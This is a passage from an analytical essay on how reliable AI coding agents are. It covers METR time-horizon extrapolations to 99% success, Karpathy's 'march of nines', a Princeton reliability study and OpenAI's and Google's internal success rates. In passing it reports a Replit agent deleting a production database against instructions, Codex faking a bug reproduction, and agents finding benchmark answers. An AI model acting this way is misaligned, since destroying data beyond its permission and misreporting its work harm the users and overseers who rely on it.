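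METR's human testers provide a check on such extrapolations. They had a k of about 0.37 and, by Ord's reading of METR's chart, succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With these figures, the Weibull formula gives professional engineers a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is absurd. Kwa notes that the testers often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task. Such failures flatten the human curve much as stray failures on easy tasks flatten an agent's, so a calculated 99% horizon of a minute or less may be a poor measure of the agent's skill.

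### What a nine costs in time

Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% success to 99.9%, cuts the failure rate tenfold. Under constant hazard, the tasks an agent can complete 99.9% of the time are about a tenth as long as those it can complete 99% of the time. To reach 99.9% on tasks it now completes 99% of the time, the agent's 50% horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. That is 12 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

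Getting from 50% to 99% takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 43 months at the slower one. Ord's 2025 rule of thumb, based on a seven-month doubling time, was about four years to reach 99% and two more for each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%).

Each additional nine of reliability takes more doublings on the shallower curves, by a factor of about 1/β for the logistic and 1/k for the Weibull. On the logistic curve with the one-fifth ratio, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 3.9 doublings, which is 14 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower. On the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it takes 5.5 doublings, or 20 and 39 months respectively.

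All these figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve, so that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the doubling times were 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. But the two trends are not independent, and the match is less clear for recent models, whose speed-up is more ambiguous at 80%, according to a footnote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers.

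The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, released about a year later. That is 2.2 doublings, compared with 3.6 for the 50% horizon. If high-reliability horizons grow at that pace, each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about 18 months, even if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. The comparison is rough because the two 80% figures come from different task sets and stray failures probably lower the later one.

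The calculation could also be too pessimistic between 2 and 30 minutes, where two of the table's 99% horizons fall. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for agents. If the same is true at high success rates, an agent that reaches 99% on three-minute tasks would need only a little more skill to reach it on 30-minute ones, whereas in the formulas that step is 3.3 doublings.

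The formulas only extend present trends. Whether the last errors are harder to remove in principle is a separate question.

### Tasks an agent always, sometimes or never solves

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's odds of success vary among tasks of the same length, although this section has so far treated them as equal. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task, six independent attempts at each would give mixed results on about 97% of tasks. It would succeed all six times on 1 task in 64 and fail all six times on another 1 in 64. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and the rest were split evenly between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved.

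Retries therefore help much less than a 50% success rate suggests. Suppose GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, and a perfect check picked out any correct attempt. Five attempts would then raise its overall success rate from 50% to 66%. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%. More attempts could not raise the rate above two-thirds unless some of the tasks it always failed were merely very hard. That is possible, since an agent with a 10% chance on each attempt fails six in a row slightly more than half the time. A task that has failed several times probably needs more information, a better model or a person.

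The same split makes careful delegation more valuable. Under constant hazard, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes. Yet it solved some tasks of around two hours on every attempt, and a company that could recognise such tasks in advance could hand them over with few failures. Recognising them is hard. Six successes in six attempts are weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of only 61% would manage that one time in twenty. A company would need a longer record on a recognisable kind of work, such as upgrades of one library, and would have to define that kind of work before looking at the results.

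A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent. If a company's queue had twice the share of tasks that GPT-5 always fails as METR's test set, GPT-5 would have a lower success rate there, even if the tasks were the same length.

Requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly still shortens the tasks it can handle. In an October 2026 preprint, cited in Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Merlet Echavarría calculates the task length at which an agent has even odds of succeeding on all four of four attempts. This length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which would reduce a 27-hour horizon to about 11.5 hours. It would be four times shorter if tasks of equal length were equally hard and the hazard were constant.

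### Is the risk constant within a task?

Differences between tasks also complicate the case against Ord's original model. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Averaging over them makes the risk appear to fall with task length, even if it is constant within each task, because the long tasks an agent still solves are mostly low-risk.

Zhao proves a stronger version. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in nearly all of METR's published figures, a logistic curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises. A Weibull fit with k below 1 has the same ambiguity, so the evidence that changed Ord's mind cannot show that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on.

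Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, passing a two-hour task twice is as likely as passing a four-hour task with the same risk per minute. The curve for two successes in a row should then match the ordinary success curve, shifted by one doubling of task length. A smaller shift means the total risk grows faster than task length.

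When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the typical shift for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes was about 0.5 doublings on the enlarged task set and 0.4 on the original. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models on the original set, the whole 95% interval was below one doubling, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The result was weaker on the enlarged set, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

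Even a solid result could mean either that an agent's mistakes compound as it works or that longer tasks are harder per minute. If mistakes compound, a company that splits a large job into shorter pieces and checks the work after each one would prevent more failures than the constant-hazard model predicts. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

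*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of program-generated exercises across 10,664 runs. It compared three ways success could fall as the exercises got longer, which were a geometric decline (a constant hazard per step), a straight line, and a sudden drop. The geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed. The kind of exercise mattered almost as much as the model.

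That is the best support so far for Ord's original idea, though it does not rule out a hazard that gradually rises or falls, and the exercises are very different from company software. The sudden drops are relevant to anyone who needs high reliability, because an agent that behaves this way has a 99% horizon not far below its 50% horizon. All the formulas above would badly underestimate that 99% horizon.

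### How many trials 99% would take

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need additional very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also change the measured horizon.

Confirming a high success rate takes many tasks, because a less reliable agent can pass a short run by luck. An agent with a true success rate of p passes n independent trials in a row with probability pⁿ. For that probability to be below 5%, n must be at least 299 when p is 99%, and 2,995 when p is 99.9%. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths. METR's enlarged set has 228 tasks in total, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

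These trial counts are minimums because they allow no failures. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks on average fails half as often as a 99% standard allows, but it would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A test that gives this agent an 80% chance of passing needs about 1,900 trials and allows up to 12 failures. The equivalent test for 99.9% needs about 19,000 trials.

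Repeating the same tasks gives much less information than running new ones. If results were as consistent across repeated runs as GPT-5's are near its horizon, six runs on each of 300 tasks (1,800 runs in total) would give about as much information as 415 independent trials.

Grading errors set another limit. If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. Agents may also have a minimum failure rate. In its note, METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts, and it tried a curve that caps an agent's success at 99.5%. With that cap and the one-fifth ratio, the 99% horizon of a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours falls from 8 minutes to 3.5, and the model can't reach 99.9% on tasks of any length.

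Large software companies have far more trials available than METR does. At 1,300 agent-written changes a week, Stripe would accumulate 1,900 in about ten days and 19,000 in fifteen weeks. But the company has to judge whether each change succeeded, and its judgments have to be more reliable than the agent. If reviewers misjudge one change in 100, the company can't tell a 99% agent from a 99.9% one by counting the changes they pass.

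## The argument that the last errors take longest to remove

Extending METR's curves to 99% gives a date only if errors keep disappearing at today's rate. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known reason to expect a long wait. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work, so good demonstrations come long before dependable products. A convincing demonstration is therefore poor evidence that a company can stop checking an agent's code. His argument does not give a date, because the work per nine, the pace of that work and the number of nines required are all uncertain. Software also differs from driving in ways that mostly shorten the wait.

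### The march of nines

Karpathy says a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, with more remaining. He thinks the same is true wherever failure would do too much harm, including in production code, where one mistake can create a security hole that leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers. He called the possible damage almost unbounded.

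If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, progress is steady in the sense that each one cuts the failure rate tenfold, but each removes fewer failures than the last. In 10,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% removes 900 failures, going from 99% to 99.9% removes 90, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine. If a product needs five nines, four-fifths of the work remains after a demonstration at 90%.

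For this to imply a long wait before companies release agents' changes unread, four things have to be true:

- Each nine takes about the same amount of work.
- Developers do that work at a steady rate.
- Company software needs many nines.
- The remaining failures are rare cases that training data and automatic grading cover poorly.

Karpathy did not mention a steady rate, but without it equal work would not mean equal time.

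He based his separate forecast of a "decade of agents" mainly on intuition, after about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail, and cited the nines as support. According to Fortune (2025), he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public ones.

### Work per nine, and the pace of the work

Karpathy bases his claim that each nine of reliability takes equal work on his memory of one project. He wasn't sure whether the team gained two or three nines over five years, so each took an average of 20 to 30 months.

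METR's data on coding agents give another estimate, which depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, each additional nine of reliability takes 12 to 20 months. If the doubling time is constant, the time per nine is constant too, which must be true for the argument to hold.

But the effort put in each year has not been constant. Patel pointed out in the interview that the current build-out could multiply the world's AI compute by ten in a year or two. If each nine required the same amount of work, the effort put in doubled every year, and the first nine took a year, the fourth would arrive after 2.3 years, four months after the third.

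The measured trend has sped up much less than that. The doubling time of METR's horizon has roughly halved since the early estimates, while the compute that developers use has grown many times over. So each nine has probably taken more compute than the one before it, and developers have kept up by spending more. If so, Karpathy's argument underestimates both the work each nine takes and how fast developers can do that work, and the two errors partly cancel. The pace of reliability gains would then depend on continued growth in spending, which any forecast that extends the trend to 2030 assumes.

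### How many nines company software needs

Human drivers, Patel's standard for self-driving cars, make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or once in seven years. For ten-mile trips, that is one mistake in 40,000 trips, which is between four and five nines of reliability. A coding agent whose changes nobody reads needs two nines if one faulty change in 100 is acceptable, and three if the limit is one in 1,000. By this measure, the agent has a lower target to reach than the car.

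The standard is harder for agents to meet because, as Patel noted, they write code constantly, so a mistake that a person would make once in seven years comes much sooner. For Stripe's agents to cause one fault in seven years at 1,300 changes a week, their fault rate would have to be about 1 in 470,000, or nearly six nines. But ordinary software teams don't meet the seven-year standard either, and even the chip designers Luu worked with only kept significant bugs below one a year.

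People fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, according to research METR mentions, so their individual steps are about 99% reliable, not 99.9%. Companies still get dependable software from them by using tests, review and gradual releases, and they can use the same checks with agents. The errors those checks miss therefore matter as much as the agent's own success rate.

A company can also undo most bad changes. If a new release breaks a search page, engineers can restore the old version within minutes, whereas nobody can undo a car crash. But some software failures are just as permanent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A company can't take back leaked personal data either. The number of nines a company needs therefore depends on what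 a change can affect. Karpathy's premise is strong for code that handles payments, permissions and stored data, and much weaker for a page layout.

Some engineers would object to unread code however few faults it had. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that owning software requires understanding it, and that people can't hand this understanding over to AI. He accepts unread code in three cases, which do not include ordinary company software: proofs of concept, personal software, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on someone else.

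### Where the comparison with self-driving cars holds

Cars drove themselves in demonstrations long before the public could buy rides in them. Karpathy mentioned a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at the Google project that became Waymo gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. Industry leaders thought so too. In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

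Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about six years after Karpathy's ride. By the end of 2025 it was selling driverless rides in five American metropolitan areas. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Karpathy considers self-driving finished when people can do without a driving licence. In late 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary way to travel in parts of some cities, but most people still need a licence to get around by car.

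In October 2025 he also considered the services uneconomic and said they relied on more human help than passengers might expect. Staff in remote centres assist the cars, so he thought companies had partly moved the driver out of sight. He said he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

Coding agents also rely on human help that outsiders don't see. Agents write all the code in 1,300 of Stripe's pull requests each week, but a person reads every one. The number of agent-written changes is therefore a poor measure of supervision, just as the number of cars with empty driver's seats is a poor measure of how much human help they get. Companies in both fields also expand gradually. Waymo opened one city at a time, and the Claude Code team dropped human review for particular files rather than for the whole product.

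A self-driving taxi that needs rescuing on one trip in ten has to carry a driver on every trip, so it saves almost nothing. A coding agent that is wrong one time in ten can still save a lot of work if a person catches the errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton University researchers, points out that this human review let coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. Companies can therefore earn money from agents and collect data on their failures years before anyone trusts them to work unsupervised.

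A coding agent also has more time than a self-driving car to catch and fix a mistake. It can run the tests, throw away a bad attempt and start again, or stop and ask. Companies can also add agents without building a vehicle for each one, and Karpathy conceded that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

Karpathy was less willing to accept Patel's suggestion that self-driving developers spent much of the long wait building basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. He replied that the models still have many gaps. He also thinks general software engineering is in some ways harder than driving, which is only one of the thousands of things people do. Law, insurance and public hostility might also cause delays. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expects something similar in knowledge work.

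The history of self-driving cars therefore supports the claim that there is a gap between demonstration and product, but it is a poor guide to how long that gap will last for coding agents. Within about a year of companies first using agents for production work, a few were already releasing low-risk changes that no person had read.

### Reliability measured apart from average success

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, neither of which involves company code. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk. The team kept only 26 of its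 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and the team set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where it could. It scored the consistency of the results on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do.

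To test robustness, the team gave each model five rewordings of every instruction, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. To test predictability, it asked each agent after a task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It then checked how often the agent had given a success a higher rating than a failure, where guessing would give 0.5.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores. The table below shows them for four of the models, averaged over the two benchmarks. Overall reliability combines consistency, predictability and robustness.

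| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency of results | Telling successes from failures | Share of accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

A consistency score of 0.71 means GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 30% and 45% of tasks, depending on how evenly its runs split. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports 79.5% accuracy on one of the two benchmarks and 62.8% on the other. It also reports a broader consistency score, which includes whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the first benchmark and 0.61 on the second by that measure.

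The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Oddly, most models coped well with broken tools but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. This sensitivity matters to any company whose engineers write tickets in their own words.

The results on confidence are the most discouraging for unsupervised work. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The most accurate model was barely better than chance at this. For most models on τ-bench, sending the least confident answers to a person would have caught no more errors than sending answers chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

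The finding of small gains is weaker than it looks. An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time, which is why the least accurate model scored 0.80. The most accurate model scored only 0.05 more, even though it consistently succeeded where the other consistently failed, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company. Taking a different route to the right answer each time also lowers an agent's overall score, which matters for audits but hardly affects whether a code change works.

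The study also can't show how hard the later nines are to reach, because none of the 15 models reached even the first nine (90% accuracy) when averaged over the two benchmarks. The least accurate model failed 83% of the time and the most accurate 20%, an improvement of about six-tenths of a nine.

The researchers discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfectly accurate model but consider it irrelevant to current models, which are far from perfect. The objection deserves more weight for unreviewed code. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on a fixed set of tasks can't have a consistency score below 0.96, so inconsistency mostly disappears by the time the agent is good enough. But the 99% has to hold for the company's own tasks and wording, and an agent at that level might still fail to identify the one change in a hundred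 that is wrong.

Two corrections have made the results more trustworthy. The first version of the study scored every task with mixed results as zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Agents could also find some of GAIA's answers, for instance in a file in their working directory or in online copies of the benchmark. After fixing both problems and adding newer models, the researchers found the same general trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

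Later studies have repeated only the part about consistency, several of them on coding tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran coding agents three times on each task. Requiring all three attempts to pass, rather than at least one, cut their scores by a factor of two to three. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same 50 tasks. Results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out across all tasks, so the average score did not show this variation.

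The largest experiment, by Bjarnason and colleagues, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they ran six agent configurations ten times each at two temperatures and calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 runs. A company that switches models because of a three-point gain in a single run may be responding to noise.

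### Rare cases and everyday lapses

Karpathy expects the late errors to come from "pockets of behavior that need patching", which appear only when a product is in real use. This is plausible for company code because he considers agents weak at work unlike anything on the internet, and a company's private libraries often fit that description. Training also favours tasks that a program can grade, while Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

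In *AgentLens* (2026), however, a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of its failures were therefore on scenarios it could pass, rather than on rare cases beyond its ability.

Retries can remove many such lapses. With enough attempts and a perfect check of each result, GLM-5.1 would have passed 31 of the 32 scenarios. GPT-5 would have gained less on METR's tasks near its horizon, because it failed a third of those tasks on every attempt. In practice the check is rarely perfect. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Codex faked the reproduction of a bug for Luu and then answered correctly on its next try, which it made only because Luu had caught the fake.

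Retrying does not fix an error that an agent makes every time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studies these confident, consistent and silent failures in coding agents. It warns against letting several attempts vote on the answer. Voting assumes that the attempts are independent, but an agent's early steps shape its later ones.

Karpathy's premise describes today's failures poorly, but it probably fits the failures at 99% reliability better. As retries and better models remove the lapses, systematic errors will make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Teams can patch these one at a time, as the Claude Code team does when it turns each incident into a test for its automated reviewer. But each patch covers only one kind of error, and rarer kinds take longer to appear.

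### What Karpathy withdrew after December 2025

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months of the interview. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he noted "a number of asterisks". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example, a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain English description and that he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier. By March he had not written a line of code in months, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder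 says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*.

Karpathy's reversal was smaller than some headlines suggested. In the October interview he called Claude and Codex extremely impressive and said he used them daily, although The Decoder's January headline says he had called agents useless. When he said that agents "just don't work", he meant agents that a company could employ like an intern, which would learn on the job and operate a computer as a person does. Willison (2025) noted that he himself preferred a different definition of an agent. Karpathy has therefore withdrawn the view that agents are not ready to do most of a programmer's typing, but he does not say in his later statements that they have become the employee he described.

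He still advised people in January to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters. The agents' errors had shifted from simple syntax mistakes to subtle conceptual ones, like those of a slightly careless junior developer. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, asking for clarification or pointing out inconsistencies. In an April talk, Sequoia Capital's *How Does Agentic Engineering Transform AI Development?* (2026), he argued that maintaining quality with agents requires a new discipline. He said looking at their code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack", because it was bloated, repetitive and brittle even when it worked. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, adds that nothing fundamental prevents AI developers from training models to write better code, though they have not yet done so.

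The jump in December 2025 is compatible with the march of nines, since gaining the first nine roughly means moving from mostly failing to mostly working. It counts more heavily against Karpathy's forecast that the problems with agents would take about ten years to work through, because the models passed what he called a threshold of coherence within two months. His reversal is good evidence that agents can complete tasks unassisted, but not that companies can release the agents' changes without reading them, because he was still telling people to check the code.

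## Success rates on companies' own code

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents finish work inside a company without help. In October 2026, its agents did so on 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon predicts 79 to 87% on tasks of that length. The writer Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 177 times too high. Those estimates do exceed the success rates inside companies, but METR's own measurements support a much smaller gap than Naam's, and part of the gap exists because the two kinds of figure measure different things.

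### How OpenAI samples, times and judges the work

The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It used an updated version of the method in OpenAI's 6 September report of the same name.

For the September report, OpenAI analysed the tasks its researchers had given agents in their ordinary work. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It then had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure where there was evidence of the outcome, leaving out uncertain cases. Its chart of success rates over time omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

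So nobody timed a person doing these tasks, and one AI system was grading another's work. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes makes the success rate too high if they are mostly runs that people gave up on, and too low if they are mostly small jobs that went well and that nobody mentioned again.

The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. A task where the agent needed even one sentence of advice doesn't count as a success, even if the result was perfect. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks alone, more than 70% would have succeeded with or without help.

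### From 79% on monitoring to 25% on inference code

The success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The kind of work mattered even more than the length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

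The second figure counts only the complex inference coding tasks that agents completed without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) made it sound worse than it is by reporting that agents failed the other 75%, which includes any tasks they completed with some help.

Inference code is probably the closest of OpenAI's published categories to ordinary commercial engineering, because it has to keep working for users under heavy load. It is also unusually specialised, so the 25% success rate on it may be too low for a typical company's tickets. OpenAI's overall rates may be too high, since its staff know the agents well, can spend heavily on them and choose which tasks to give them. None of the published rates is near the 90% needed for agents to complete ordinary tickets unassisted.

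In the same September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the low success rates, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still need help with most tasks that take an afternoon.

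### How the delegated work changed

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, EconoTimes reports. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better models.

There is evidence of some changes that would raise the overall success rate and others that would lower it. Monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August, according to OpenAI's September report. Agents are good at monitoring, so more of it would raise the overall rate. If a tenth of all tasks moved from inference code to monitoring, the rate would rise by about five percentage points even if the agents did not improve.

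People have also begun to give agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who had asked OpenAI's agent Codex to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI partly corrects for this by comparing tasks of similar estimated length. But if researchers also began to delegate harder two-hour tasks, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

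### "AI slop", and why researchers still want the agents

Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that looks finished. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Yet when OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day on average.

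An agent that needs help with half its tasks can be worth this much because a researcher can run several at once and step in when one gets stuck. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that agents can work unsupervised.

### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google has also published data on its agents' internal work in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its public description of how it built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October 2026.

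Naam expressed both companies' results as 80% horizons. His central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes. He compared these with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is the time horizon that METR would be expected to find for the model, based on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours itself.

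The reconstruction gives the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon about as long as METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours, which Kinniment and colleagues reported in late November. Either the index overstates what METR would have found, or METR's new tasks are much harder than its old ones.

Naam also compares each company's internal results with the index scores of its own models. This gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours if the internal horizons are the same 12 and 9 minutes. His largest ratios are about four times as high because they compare the companies' agents with the best model available.

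### The ratio with METR's own 80% figures

The table compares the same internal horizons with METR's results. Where only a 50% horizon is available, the 80% horizon is assumed to be a fifth or a tenth as long, the two ends of the range found for recent models.

| Source of the benchmark 80% horizon | Horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes | Ratio to Google's 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, best model on 1 September | 26.7 h | 133 | 177 |
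| Index, each company's own models | 6–7 h | 33 | 41 |
| METR's 27 hours, divided by five | 5.4 h | 27 | 36 |
| METR's 27 hours, divided by ten | 2.7 h | 13 | 18 |
| METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, divided by five | 2.3 h | 11 | 15 |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 min | 6 | 8 |

Only the last row uses an 80% horizon that METR estimated directly, but it compares Opus 4.6, a model from February, with internal data mostly from the autumn. For OpenAI, the fairest ratio is probably between 11 and 27. By October its researchers had models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but these may not have been as good as the best in METR's November update. Naam's matched ratio of 33 is a little above that range, and his 133 is far above it.

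OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check on Naam's estimate of 12 minutes. If the tasks in each group cluster around the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one), a logistic curve through the October rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close enough to Naam's estimate to suggest that he has not exaggerated how weak OpenAI's agents are.

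But the 16-minute figure is extrapolated from tasks that take two hours or more. A single horizon also hides differences between kinds of work. Agents succeed at monitoring tasks 79% of the time, so their 80% horizon for that work is roughly the length of a typical monitoring task. Their success rate on inference code is 25%, so even their 50% horizon there must be shorter than a typical task.

The 50% horizon is safer to compare because it involves less guesswork. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is about five times OpenAI's figure. Applying METR's chart to work like OpenAI's therefore means dividing the 50% horizon by between five and 12.

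Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The published rates are consistent with this. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March and 16 minutes for October, while the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. Agents got much better at long tasks, but these figures do not show that they became dependable on short ones.

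### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the right measure. This is a good objection to the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 23 times the one METR estimated for Opus 4.6. Time horizons grow exponentially, so a modest error in the index can become a large error in hours. But the objection doesn't remove the gap, because METR's own results still give a ratio above ten for OpenAI.

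Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case results from inside those two companies would be weak evidence about the best agents. Anthropic's published figures can't settle this. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The figure is a share of the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, so it doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the tasks it tries.

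In an outside assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, which Naam calls irresponsible. A large lead for Anthropic would weaken the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but would hardly affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with their own models' scores.

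The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to implement an idea that cannot work. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a company's staff often learn whether a task is possible only by trying it.

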